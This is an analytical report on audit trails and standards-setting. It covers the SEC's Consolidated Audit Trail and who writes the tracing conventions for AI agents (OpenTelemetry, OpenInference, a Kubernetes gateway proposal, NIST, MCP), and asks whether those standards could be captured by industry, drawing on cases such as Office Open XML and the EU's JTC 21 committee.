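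Citadel Securities (2025) also objected that the SEC had kept the CAT out of the budget that Congress approves, even though the SEC had ordered the project and relied on it. The objection is strong because neither the SEC nor the exchanges that chose the design had much reason to ask whether a particular data field was worth its cost. The SEC could ask for more data without finding the money, and the exchanges could try to recover the cost from brokers.

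### Removing the customers' names

The original plan was for the CAT to hold enough personal data to identify the customer behind any order. The SEC removed that data in three steps.

| Date | What firms no longer had to report |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the US |
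| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, and names and addresses of companies |

The last order also allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data that the CAT already held.

The CAT still has a code for each customer, so regulators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers. To identify the customer, they look up the account codes linked to the customer code and ask each broker for the details. The old blue sheets include names but neither code, so matching them to the CAT takes extra work. Brokers normally have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request.

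The privacy case against the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) begins with the danger of keeping so much data in one place. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The group fears foreign hackers and warrantless surveillance, and it argues that the earlier data collection breached the constitutional right to privacy. A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened these concerns. The SEC has asked the public what controls would stop an official from using the CAT to target someone out of personal or political hostility. Most people in such a database have done nothing wrong, and officials could search it without their brokers' cooperation.

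Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, opposed the 2025 change. "We are wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime," she said in a statement that CFO Brew quotes. She argued that regulators would find it harder to understand suspicious trading and contain a disruption, and that delay during a fraud costs investors money. Mark Uyeda, the acting chairman, replied that the SEC still had "more than sufficient investigative tools".

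Uyeda is probably right about many ordinary investigations. If someone buys shares shortly before a takeover, investigators can wait ten days for the names because the brokers will still have the records. Crenshaw's objection carries more weight when the fraud is still going on or when the trading runs through many brokers. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many cases the change would delay or prevent, so it is hard to judge how much enforcement the SEC gave up.

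The change may also have moved some of the privacy risk elsewhere. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, warned the SEC that one response to a blue-sheet request could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. If investigators use blue sheets more because the CAT has no names, more of these files will circulate. The forum proposed a replacement in which regulators would send brokers the codes of the accounts they were investigating and receive details for only those accounts. The SEC agrees that such a system could reduce its reliance on blue sheets.

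A similar arrangement could work for the shop's refund agent. The shop could give the regulator traces that replace each customer's name with a code, and disclose the name only for a refund under investigation. The shop would have to keep the list that connects codes to customers, and the regulator would need the right to request entries from it.

Part of the case for keeping the CAT does not depend on names. The CAT records cancelled orders, which the blue sheets omit, and some traders place orders they plan to cancel in order to create a false impression of demand. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (2025) that the system has exposed misconduct the SEC could not have found without it, though the group agrees that the CAT took far too long to build.

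### The SEC's plan to take over

By the summer of 2026, the SEC had decided that CAT's structure was at fault. Atkins (2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*) told the exchanges that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for running and funding the system. On 20 November, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613. Under the proposal, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose, and Congress would fund the system.

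Groups that had often disagreed about the CAT support the idea. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Citadel, the main brokers' association and the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe among those that favour funding from Congress. All of them would benefit if taxpayers took over the cost. Nasdaq and Cboe also want exchanges to have equal access to the data, and the brokers' association suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could keep operating the system.

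The proposal would also require most of the clocks that time events to stay within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard, and firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and during the day. When several firms report on one order, a slow clock at one of them can make a cancellation appear to come before the order it cancelled. Events could appear out of order in the same way when agents work across companies, and the OpenTelemetry conventions for AI do not set a similar limit on clock error.

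Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the exchanges will keep running the CAT in the meantime. Atkins expects the transition would probably not finish until late 2027. The current permission to bill brokers expires a few months later, on 31 March 2028. If Congress has not provided the money by then, the SEC will have to approve another way of charging the industry or find other funds.

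## Who is writing the standards for agent traces now?

Engineers wrote the tracing formats that AI agents use, and most of those engineers work for companies that sell AI, cloud services or monitoring software. No regulator commissioned the formats. By contrast, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail and had to approve their plan.

Several groups control different parts of the standards. OpenTelemetry defines the names and meanings of its fields, while other projects write libraries that fill them in. A group within Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many computers, has proposed fields for permissions. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is encouraging companies to agree on standards for agents. The ISO and European logging drafts let each provider choose most of its fields, which it may take from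 one of these projects.

### How a new field gets into OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI group in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The group began with a few facts about each call to a language model, such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the delay. Robbins and Molkova (2025), who both worked at Microsoft, wrote that the group's conventions would make it easier to monitor, troubleshoot and optimise AI models.

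A regulator that wanted the conventions to include a field for the permission behind each tool call could have a staff member propose it on GitHub, where the project keeps its files, and argue for it in the group's weekly meetings. OpenTelemetry opens these meetings to anyone, records them, and holds a separate weekly session on agents. But under OpenTelemetry's *Membership, Roles, and Responsibilities*, at least one "approver" must approve a change, and the group's maintainers decide when to merge it.

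To become an approver, a person must have reviewed the group's work for at least a month, have written or reviewed at least ten substantial changes, and be nominated by a maintainer. The existing maintainers elect new ones. A regulator's employee could qualify, but only after doing a good deal of technical work.

Larger changes need more support. OpenTelemetry's *Project Management* requires a project leader, engineers and at least two sponsors from the Technical Committee, which oversees OpenTelemetry's technical work. Under the template for new projects, formal enhancement proposals generally need working prototypes in at least two programming languages. This rule is sensible because a prototype soon reveals fields that software cannot fill in, but it also favours organisations with spare engineers, which few regulators have.

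Reviewers are also scarce. The main conventions project prioritizes work on its roadmap, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may delay or refuse other work. The new repository for the AI conventions had 123 open issues 17 days after OpenTelemetry created it, although some presumably came from the old repository.

Some developers at start-ups have found the approver rules frustrating. In September 2024, Molkova proposed that the group also write the libraries that produce AI telemetry, in *Expand GenAI project to cover instrumentation libraries* (lmolkova, 2024). A developer of OpenLIT, one of the existing libraries, asked to become an approver because the work would affect OpenLIT's software. Molkova cited the rules on past contributions, and the developer replied that the process seemed "very closed source". Another participant favoured a looser test because similar projects had usually had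 too few people.

The proposal's first list of approvers included people from two other start-ups, Langtrace and Traceloop. By 2 December 2026, neither person was a maintainer or approver on OpenTelemetry's membership list. They may have moved on to other work.

### Who holds the votes and the posts

Contributors elect a nine-member Governance Committee, which sets priorities for all of OpenTelemetry and settles disputes. OpenTelemetry's charter gives a vote to every maintainer and approver, and to anyone who made at least 20 contributions in the past year. Comments count as contributions, so a regulator's employee who commented 20 times in a year could vote, just as an engineer could. Of the 702 people eligible to vote in 2025, 273 did, according to OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2025 Governance Committee Election Results* (2025).

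People with fewer than 20 contributions can apply for an exception. The charter encourages applications from maintainers of products that depend on OpenTelemetry and from representatives of major organisations that use it, but it does not mention regulators.

The project also limits the power of any one company. The charter allows no more than two Governance Committee members from the same employer and bars companies from campaigning for their staff. OpenTelemetry's rules for the Technical Committee limit each employer to a quarter of the members.

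The table shows who employs the people closest to the AI conventions, along with the "specification sponsors", who help to review OpenTelemetry's wider specification.

| Role | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the AI conventions | 2 | Grafana Labs, Microsoft |
| Approvers of the AI conventions | 5 | Not on the membership list; one username includes "Splunk" |
| Sponsors of the AI group | 2 | Both Grafana Labs |
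| Specification sponsors, January 2025 | 13 | Dynatrace, Microsoft and Splunk (two each); Cisco, Google, Grafana Labs, Honeycomb, Lightstep, MyDecisiveAI and Oracle (one each) |

The two maintainers are Molkova and Trask Stalnaker. Molkova has since moved to Grafana Labs, according to SoCal Linux Expo's *Liudmila Molkova*, and OpenTelemetry listed Stalnaker as a Microsoft employee in January 2025. All 13 specification sponsors on that list worked for technology companies. Three of them worked for Cisco or Splunk, which Cisco owns.

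Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, had two people on each committee after the 2025 elections, according to Gutierrez, who is one of the four. Two is the most that one employer can have on the Governance Committee. The four also included both sponsors of the AI group, Molkova and Ted Young. Both committees limit how many members can come from one employer, but the rules for maintainers and approvers set no similar limit for a single group. The balance on the Governance Committee may have changed since then, because OpenTelemetry (2026) announced new election results on 29 October.

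An early OpenTelemetry list of the wider group of contributors included Amazon, Elastic, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with start-ups such as Langtrace, OpenLIT, Scorecard and Traceloop. These companies pay for much of the work, and their engineers know what the software can record. None of the contributors listed was responsible for investigating companies after incidents.

### OpenInference and the other rival formats

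OpenInference is an older set of conventions from Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools. Arize's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation for AI Observability* describes OpenInference as complementary to OpenTelemetry. The two use the same tracing software, but OpenInference gives many fields different names. Groves put it in the lowest tier of his ranking because its software turned standard names, which begin with "gen_ai", into names that begin with "llm".

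The two have since begun to merge. In May 2026, Arize offered to donate its libraries, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). The offer covered code in four programming languages but excluded OpenInference's conventions, so OpenTelemetry's names would remain the standard. Villela, of the monitoring company Dynatrace, writes that Arize made the donation in June and that the code will form the basis of OpenTelemetry's AI libraries.

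Traceloop's OpenLLMetry has moved the same way. Traceloop offered to donate more than 40 libraries. Groves found that OpenLLMetry had switched to the "gen_ai" prefix in early 2026, though some of its libraries lagged behind. A recent version that Villela ran already used several of the standard names.

OpenTelemetry now has a translator for companies that still use the older names. It runs inside the Collector, a program that gathers telemetry and forwards it to storage. By default it adds the standard names and keeps the originals, but a company can have it delete each original after translating it. An investigator would want the originals to check whether the translation was right. The translator can't supply facts the software never recorded, so it could rename an existing field for the shop's permission but couldn't fill in a missing one.

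### A Kubernetes proposal that records permissions

Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking* comes closest to filling the gap in the shop's trace. It proposes a format for gateways, programs that sit between an agent and its tools and can block requests. A gateway that checks a request would add a span recording the action, "allow" or "deny", and the rule that decided it. If no rule allowed the request, the span would show that the gateway refused it by default.

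In the proposal's main example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data. The gateway refuses because the user's role does not permit deletion, and it records the refusal in a separate audit span. The check has the outcome "success" because it worked properly, so an investigator who searched for failed checks would miss the refusal.

Suppose the shop put its refund tool behind such a gateway and wrote both permissions as rules, one allowing refunds up to £100 and the other allowing refunds of recalled goods up to £200. If the agent tried to refund £140 on order A1010, the first rule would not allow it. The gateway would check that the order was for a recalled kettle and apply the second rule. The trace would then include the recall rule, which was missing from the six original spans.

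This works only if the limits exist as rules. The gateway would not detect a limit that appeared only in the agent's written instructions, or a tool call that bypassed the gateway. The proposal also has no field for a human's approval. If a manager approved an exception by clicking a button elsewhere, the span might record "allow" without naming the manager.

The proposal would also pass along two identifiers with each request, one for the agent and one for the user who delegated authority to it. These would help an investigator tell two permissions apart if the delivery manager had granted one and the product manager the other. If one manager had granted both, the user's identifier would be the same for each, and the investigator would have to rely on the name of the rule.

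The new fields are only a proposal, which suggests OpenTelemetry could adopt them later. Its examples also show how easily formats diverge. The proposal tells developers to follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, but its examples identify the model provider with "gen_ai.system", a field OpenTelemetry had replaced in version 1.37.

### What the US government is doing

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three pillars:

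- helping industry lead the development of agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols for agents;
- research on agents' security and identity.

The announcement presents standards mainly as a way to speed up adoption. NIST argues that companies will be slow to use agents if people do not trust them or if agents cannot work with each other's systems. It also wants to secure American dominance in the technology. Investigators could benefit from more reliable agents, but the announcement does not include providing them with evidence among its goals.

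The work on identity is the most relevant to traces. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on a concept paper about how to identify agents and control what they may do. According to shiwani42's blog post *Who Is That Agent?*, the project also covers auditing, including tamper-proof logs of what an agent did, what it intended and why. Intent would be much harder to record than permission, because even a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it intended.

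NIST also planned listening sessions on the obstacles to using agents. The law firm Pillsbury reports that these were for finance, health care and education, and the feedback would inform future standards and guidance. Banks and hospitals already answer to regulators that inspect their records, so they could have told NIST what their examiners ask for. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and businesses can generally choose whether to follow its guidance.

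### Protocols, security logs and internet drafts

The maintainers of MCP, the protocol that connects many agents to their tools, could also affect what agent traces contain. Anthropic created MCP and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The foundation's board handles money and admits new projects, but MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. They could require every tool call to carry an identifier for the permission that allowed it, whatever OpenTelemetry decided to call the field.

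Security teams have their own formats. Amazon, Splunk and other companies launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework in 2022 so that security products could share records of events such as logins and changes to permissions. Security teams care more about who was allowed to do what than a developer looking for a slow tool call does.

Anyone can submit a draft, including one on audit trails for agents, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires after six months unless someone renews it or the IETF takes it further. The presence of a draft on the IETF's website therefore does not mean that the IETF supports the proposed format.

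The table compares the main efforts.

| | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | OpenInference | Kubernetes proposal | NIST initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitoring, troubleshooting and optimisation | Tracing AI applications | Recording what passes through gateways | Secure, compatible agents and wide adoption |
| Intended reader | Developers and operators | Developers | Operators and security teams | Companies that build and use agents |
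| Authority | No standard field | No standard field | Deciding rule and delegating user | A research topic, under identity |
| Human approval | No standard field | No standard field | No field | Not among the three pillars |
| Status | In development | In use; merging into OpenTelemetry | Proposal | Launched February 2026 |
| Who decides | The group's maintainers and approvers | Arize | Kubernetes contributors | NIST, with industry leading on standards |
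| Regulators' role | None reserved, but anyone can take part | None reserved | None reserved | Run by a government agency that does not regulate AI |

### How a default becomes a standard

OpenTelemetry cannot force anyone to use its conventions, which spread because they come with software that developers already want. Greptime shows that one added line of setup code is enough to start tracing a Python program's calls to OpenAI's models. Austin Parker, a core contributor to OpenTelemetry, leans towards building telemetry into agent frameworks, as some already do. In TechTarget's *OpenTelemetry adapts to AI observability*, he compares this approach to the standard setup in most cars.

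Monitoring products then reinforce the choice. Groves lists Datadog and Grafana among the companies that design their AI dashboards around the standard names. Developers get working charts with no extra effort if they use those names, but may not if they invent their own. Few developers will add a field for permissions if no dashboard displays it.

Software that people already use can also shape the next version of OpenTelemetry. The agent framework Pydantic AI had its own fields for evaluations, and OpenTelemetry adopted them in version 1.38. Vendors that have built fields for approvals could get them adopted the same way. A regulator does not ship a framework, so it would have to persuade a framework's developers to add the fields it wants.

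Existing libraries still produce old field names by default under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, and AI coding tools may prolong the use of those names. Groves warns that language models tend to copy the most common code, and in May most public examples still used conventions older than version 1.37. He recommends giving the model the current documentation and checking what the finished software produces.

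The evidence for adoption varies a lot in quality. Groves ran the most useful kind of test by examining how individual products handle the standard names, but he works for a company that sells monitoring software and his ranking was informal. Arize (2026) reports 5.6 million downloads of OpenInference's basic packages a month. Automated systems often download the same package every time they rebuild a program, so the number of companies using it could be far lower. Traceloop claims tens of thousands of users for OpenLLMetry without explaining how it counted them. A survey by Elastic, cited by Greptime, found that 89% of organisations running OpenTelemetry in live systems considered vendors' compliance with it very important or critical, but this finding doesn't show whether vendors comply.

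The final step, in which auditors ask for whatever the monitoring products show, is more of a prediction. It is plausible because an auditor will find it much easier to request an existing report than a record nobody keeps. The SEC's idea of basing audit-trail reports on FIX, a protocol many trading firms already use, follows similar logic.

A regulator that dislikes the default conventions may soon be able to publish its own. Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry accepted a proposal in May 2026 to let outside organisations publish conventions on top of the central list, and that the Collector gained its first support for the new format in June. Each set of conventions would have a web address that traces could include, so software could look up what a field meant and check whether the data followed the rules. A regulator could define a permission field this way without waiting for the AI group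 to agree, but it would still need frameworks to fill the field in, or a law requiring companies to do so.

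## How do standards get captured, and is it happening to agent traces?

A standard is captured when it is steered towards the interests of some of its writers at the expense of those it should serve. Most of the people who write the conventions for agent traces work for companies that sell AI or monitoring software, and the conventions have no field for who authorised an action. Capture could explain the missing field, but so could neglect, if the writers don't need it and the people who do never asked for it.

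Suppose a regulator wants to know why the shop's trace has no field for the refund permission. Perhaps someone proposed one two years ago, and engineers from companies that run agents argued it down because it would make their employers easier to sue. Or perhaps nobody ever proposed it. The published list of fields would be the same either way, so the regulator would have to read the discussions behind it. If nobody proposed the field, the regulator may be able to get it added with a good proposal, but companies that blocked it once would probably block it again.

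### The cost of taking part

Standards committees rarely have rules that exclude anyone. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed US and European companies about international product and accounting standards. They found that money and technical skill did not guarantee influence. Companies also needed early news of a committee's plans and a national body that could represent them well, and European companies were more likely to have both. A group that first hears of a standard when the draft appears has to persuade committee members to undo work they have already agreed on.

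JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, is hard for outsiders to follow. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites an expert from a non-profit who said it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office and pay staff to follow the work.

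The EU funds four organisations to represent people who might otherwise be absent from standard-setting. The European Commission puts their average annual grants at €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. These grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. None of the four has a vote, but they do have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

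Taking part in OpenTelemetry is free. But if the AI group's two weekly sessions last an hour each, a regulator's engineer would spend about 100 hours a year in them before reviewing any code, and would still have to follow MCP and Kubernetes separately. These demands give an advantage to whoever can spare the time, but they lead to capture only when someone uses that advantage to steer the result.

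### Packed votes

The best-known case of alleged vote-packing concerns office document formats. In 2006, the international standards body ISO approved OpenDocument, a format that IBM and Sun supported. Microsoft wanted the same status for its format, Office Open XML, partly because some governments had begun to prefer open standards when buying software. Approval required two-thirds of the participating national bodies that voted to vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be against.

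| Ballot | Participating members in favour | All votes against |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

Shortly before Sweden decided its position for the first ballot, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined its committee, and the committee voted yes. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they joined and voted in favour. Microsoft called this a mistake by one employee. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. A Swedish yes would not have changed the result, since it would have brought the yes votes to 18 of 33 participating members, or 55%, which was too few to pass.

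Several other countries became participating members shortly before the ballot, and most of them voted yes. Many then ignored the document committee's other ballots, so the committee struggled to reach the turnout its rules required.

Microsoft's rivals, notably IBM, also lobbied. A country can also have its own reasons to support a format that most of its offices use. The text changed between the ballots in response to thousands of comments, so some countries may have switched their votes because they thought it had improved. The Swedish case is the clearest evidence of attempted capture because it includes a written offer.

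People involved in JTC 21 describe something similar. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that delegates from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who used to follow the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by someone from the same company who represented a different country.

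Packing a vote would achieve less at OpenTelemetry, because the elected Governance Committee does not normally decide on individual fields. A company would have more influence over those fields if it placed a few approvers in the AI group.

### Optional fields and private extensions

A company can capture a standard without winning a vote if the standard leaves the important part undefined. Kerberos is a standard method for computers on a network to check who is logging in. Its messages had a field for "authorization data", but the standard did not fully define its contents. In Windows 2000, Microsoft used this field to list each user's groups, which help determine what files that user can open.

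At first Microsoft did not publish the format, so another company's Kerberos server could confirm who a user was but could not fully replace Microsoft's. Microsoft published it in 2000, but under terms that treated the document as a trade secret and barred readers from using it to build compatible products. Microsoft later released the format for general use.

A loosely defined field for permissions in agent traces could be captured in the same way. Every vendor could claim to support the field while filling it with codes that only its own product could read. The first version of Office Open XML contained a milder example. A setting called "autoSpaceLikeWord95" meant that other companies' software should copy the spacing of Word 95, but the standard didn't describe that spacing.

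Private extensions can also improve a standard, as Pydantic AI's evaluation fields did when OpenTelemetry adopted them. It would be more worrying if a vendor kept its definitions secret or argued against a shared field while selling its own version.

Committees can also weaken a standard by turning requirements into recommendations. An expert active in both the European and the international AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying had often reduced ISO's AI standards to recommendations. This may be why the draft ISO/IEC 24970 is so weakly worded on what a log entry should contain, but the committee might also have chosen that wording in good faith, given the range of systems it had to cover. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's discussions are not public.

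### Control of timing

Companies with large staffs cope better when a standard is rushed. Office Open XML went through a fast-track procedure that gave countries five months to vote on a specification of about 6,000 pages. Delegates then had five days at a meeting in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with more than 1,000 proposed responses to the countries' comments. They settled most of the responses in a single written ballot, without discussing them individually.

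Companies can also benefit from delay. JTC 21 argued for months over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that large American companies wanted it to serve as the AI Act's standard on quality management. It also reports that a Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was JTC 21's editor for it. The dispute delayed the start of the European work by more than a year.

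The international standard drew serious objections. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that it covers an organisation's processes, while the AI Act covers products. The Commission also found that the standard treats "risk" as risk to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act.

Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that the companies had caused delays on purpose to keep the work at the international level. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no direct evidence from them. The companies may simply have wanted to reuse a standard they already followed, which would have caused the same delay.

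Attempts to catch up could make the process less inclusive and transparent. In December 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described a new calendar under which JTC 21 would strictly limit the time for resolving comments on its drafts. The consumer organisation ANEC warns in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. A short deadline will probably hurt a volunteer who reads drafts in the evenings more than a company with full-time staff.

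### Standards that the public must pay to read

People can't easily criticise a rule they have to pay to read. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four European standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law (*CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, 2024, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA).

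The standards bodies replied that the ruling left their copyright intact, in CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). ISO and its sister body, the IEC, sued the Commission later that year. They argued that the Commission should have consulted them and considered international standards separately before disclosing any, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025).

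The court went further in April 2026, in a case about cigarettes. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to check whether cigarettes met EU limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. EU law specifies ISO standards for measuring these, but the EU had not published the standards. The court ruled that any interested party must be able to use the official method to verify compliance, and that access to it must be free and unrestricted (Baldari, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) again notes that the judgment did not affect copyright.

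A group that wanted to check the hiring agent's logs would be in much the same position as the foundation. It should be able to read the European logging standard for free once the European Commission cites it. But the Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. The group would therefore gain the right to free access only after the committee had settled the contents.

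Before then, critics can still comment on a draft during its public enquiry. According to ETUC, anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can do this, even without joining the national standards body. Some of those bodies let people read drafts online during the enquiry.

Paywalls are weak evidence of capture because, as Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money*, the standards bodies rely on sales to fund their work. If access were free, they would have to find that money elsewhere, possibly from the companies that already dominate many committees.

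The system may soon change. A Commission official told a hearing in March 2026 that, under the court's rulings, standards should be public, free and accessible (EESC (2026), a summary by the EU's economic and social committee). By October, the Commission had proposed a new regulation on standards that would add requirements for transparency and inclusiveness (Adach (2026), *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

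### Who sits on the European AI committee?

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory built one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, then added people described as members in others' posts and a few from conference pages and other sources. It found 143 people.

| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
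| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The report's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

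The list is probably incomplete, since Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership and the Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered. It may also be biased, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, though the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. The group opposes corporate lobbying, and its report calls the companies' behaviour "tactics". But it explains its method, and several people involved in the work told it that the list looked accurate.

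In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission initially accepted the main point, that industry was still the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had many more experts on the AI committee than on committees for other product safety laws.

A newer count seems to contradict the first. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission said in February 2026 that the results show civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, so outsiders cannot see how many members answered or who counted as independent.

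The two counts could both be right, because the questionnaire may have classed self-employed consultants as independents, while Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry. If all 24 consultants on its list were reclassified as independents, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Some consultants may be truly independent, but others work for clients with a stake in the standard, and they do not have to declare their clients publicly.

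Membership numbers may also be a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Delegations from the national committees vote on the European drafts. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee.

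Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also report an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees, and warn that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI association, and Jäck works for an institute linked to an investment firm. They are more concerned about small companies than about the public, but their paper suggests that campaigners are not the only people complaining about large companies.

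Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and make the committee's minutes public. The Commission replied that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. The need for expertise is a good reason to let those companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the experts, since publishing their affiliations would exclude nobody.

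The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision of 25 November 2026. She judged that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society, and she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether large companies have captured the committee.

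### The case for leaving it to engineers

Engineers know what software can record. A lawyer might ask developers to record the permission behind every tool call without realising that a shop's agent uses one password for all its refunds. The payment software could not determine which permission applied, and developers would probably fill the permission field with the same value every time.

Shared formats help auditors even when engineers designed them for someone else. An auditor who has learned OpenTelemetry's fields can read traces from many companies and more easily spot when one company uses a field incorrectly.

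Governments make mistakes too, as the Consolidated Audit Trail's long delays and the FAA's corrections to its recorder rules showed. If a government had fixed a list of fields for AI agents in early 2024, before MCP existed, the list might have had no place for tools that another company runs.

Engineers can write a standard and a public authority can check it, as the Commission did with ISO/IEC 42001. This works when the law is clear about what the standard must achieve. But the Commission checks each draft against the AI Act, which does not expressly require a log to record a manager's approval of a decision to reject a job applicant. A reviewer could therefore approve a logging standard without noticing that it omits this approval.

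### Telling capture from neglect in agent tracing

An investigator could look for capture in the history of a missing field by asking four questions.

| Question | Suggests capture | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone propose a field for permission or approval? | Yes, perhaps repeatedly | No, or only in passing |
| What happened to the proposal? | Reviewers refused it or kept postponing it | Nobody found time to review it |
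| Who objected? | People whose employers benefit from the gap | Nobody, or people with no clear stake |
| What reasons did they give? | Reasons they did not apply to similar fields | Faults that the proposer could fix |

A refusal to add a permission identifier would not prove capture, because the reviewer could have a fair engineering reason. For example, the reviewer might object that most frameworks have no information about which permission an agent is using, and the proposer could answer that with a working prototype. A privacy objection would be hard to take seriously, because the project already has optional fields for the full text of customers' messages.

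Anyone can apply these tests to OpenTelemetry, because its proposals and the objections to them are public and carry their writers' names or usernames. The evidence so far fits neglect better than capture. TinyFish's explanation is that the writers had developers in mind, which would be neglect. The 2024 dispute with the OpenLIT developer was about who could approve code, not audit fields.

Monitoring companies often charge by the amount of data they store, so extra fields would bring them a little more revenue. A company is more likely to gain from the lack of a shared field if its own agents might exceed their permissions. Microsoft is in both positions because it sells monitoring software and runs its own agents. These incentives don't show that anyone opposed a shared field.

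It does not show that nobody did, either, so capture remains possible but unproven. A proposal could be among the 123 issues open in OpenTelemetry's new AI repository in May 2026. To find out, someone would have to search the open and closed proposals in both the old and new repositories for terms such as "approval", "delegation" and "audit", and read the replies.

MCP is a slightly different case because its specification does address audits. The June 2025 version recommends that software ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and log tool use "for audit purposes". It does not define what the log should contain, so two companies could follow the advice and keep records that an auditor could not compare. This may be a reasonable division of labour, with MCP carrying the messages and other projects defining the records. It would look more like capture if someone had proposed a common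 audit format and companies that run agents had blocked it.

MCP's maintainers also discuss formal proposals in public. Under their process in late 2025, they could mark a proposal as "dormant" if none of them agreed to sponsor it within six months. A dormant proposal for an audit field would suggest neglect, although maintainers who disliked the idea could also let it go dormant by staying silent.

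The tests do not work for the European logging standard because JTC 21's working documents are confidential. Under its code of conduct, participants are also not supposed to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the public has a right to see minutes and lists of participants. If a company argued against logging the manager's approval, the rejected applicant would have no way to find out.

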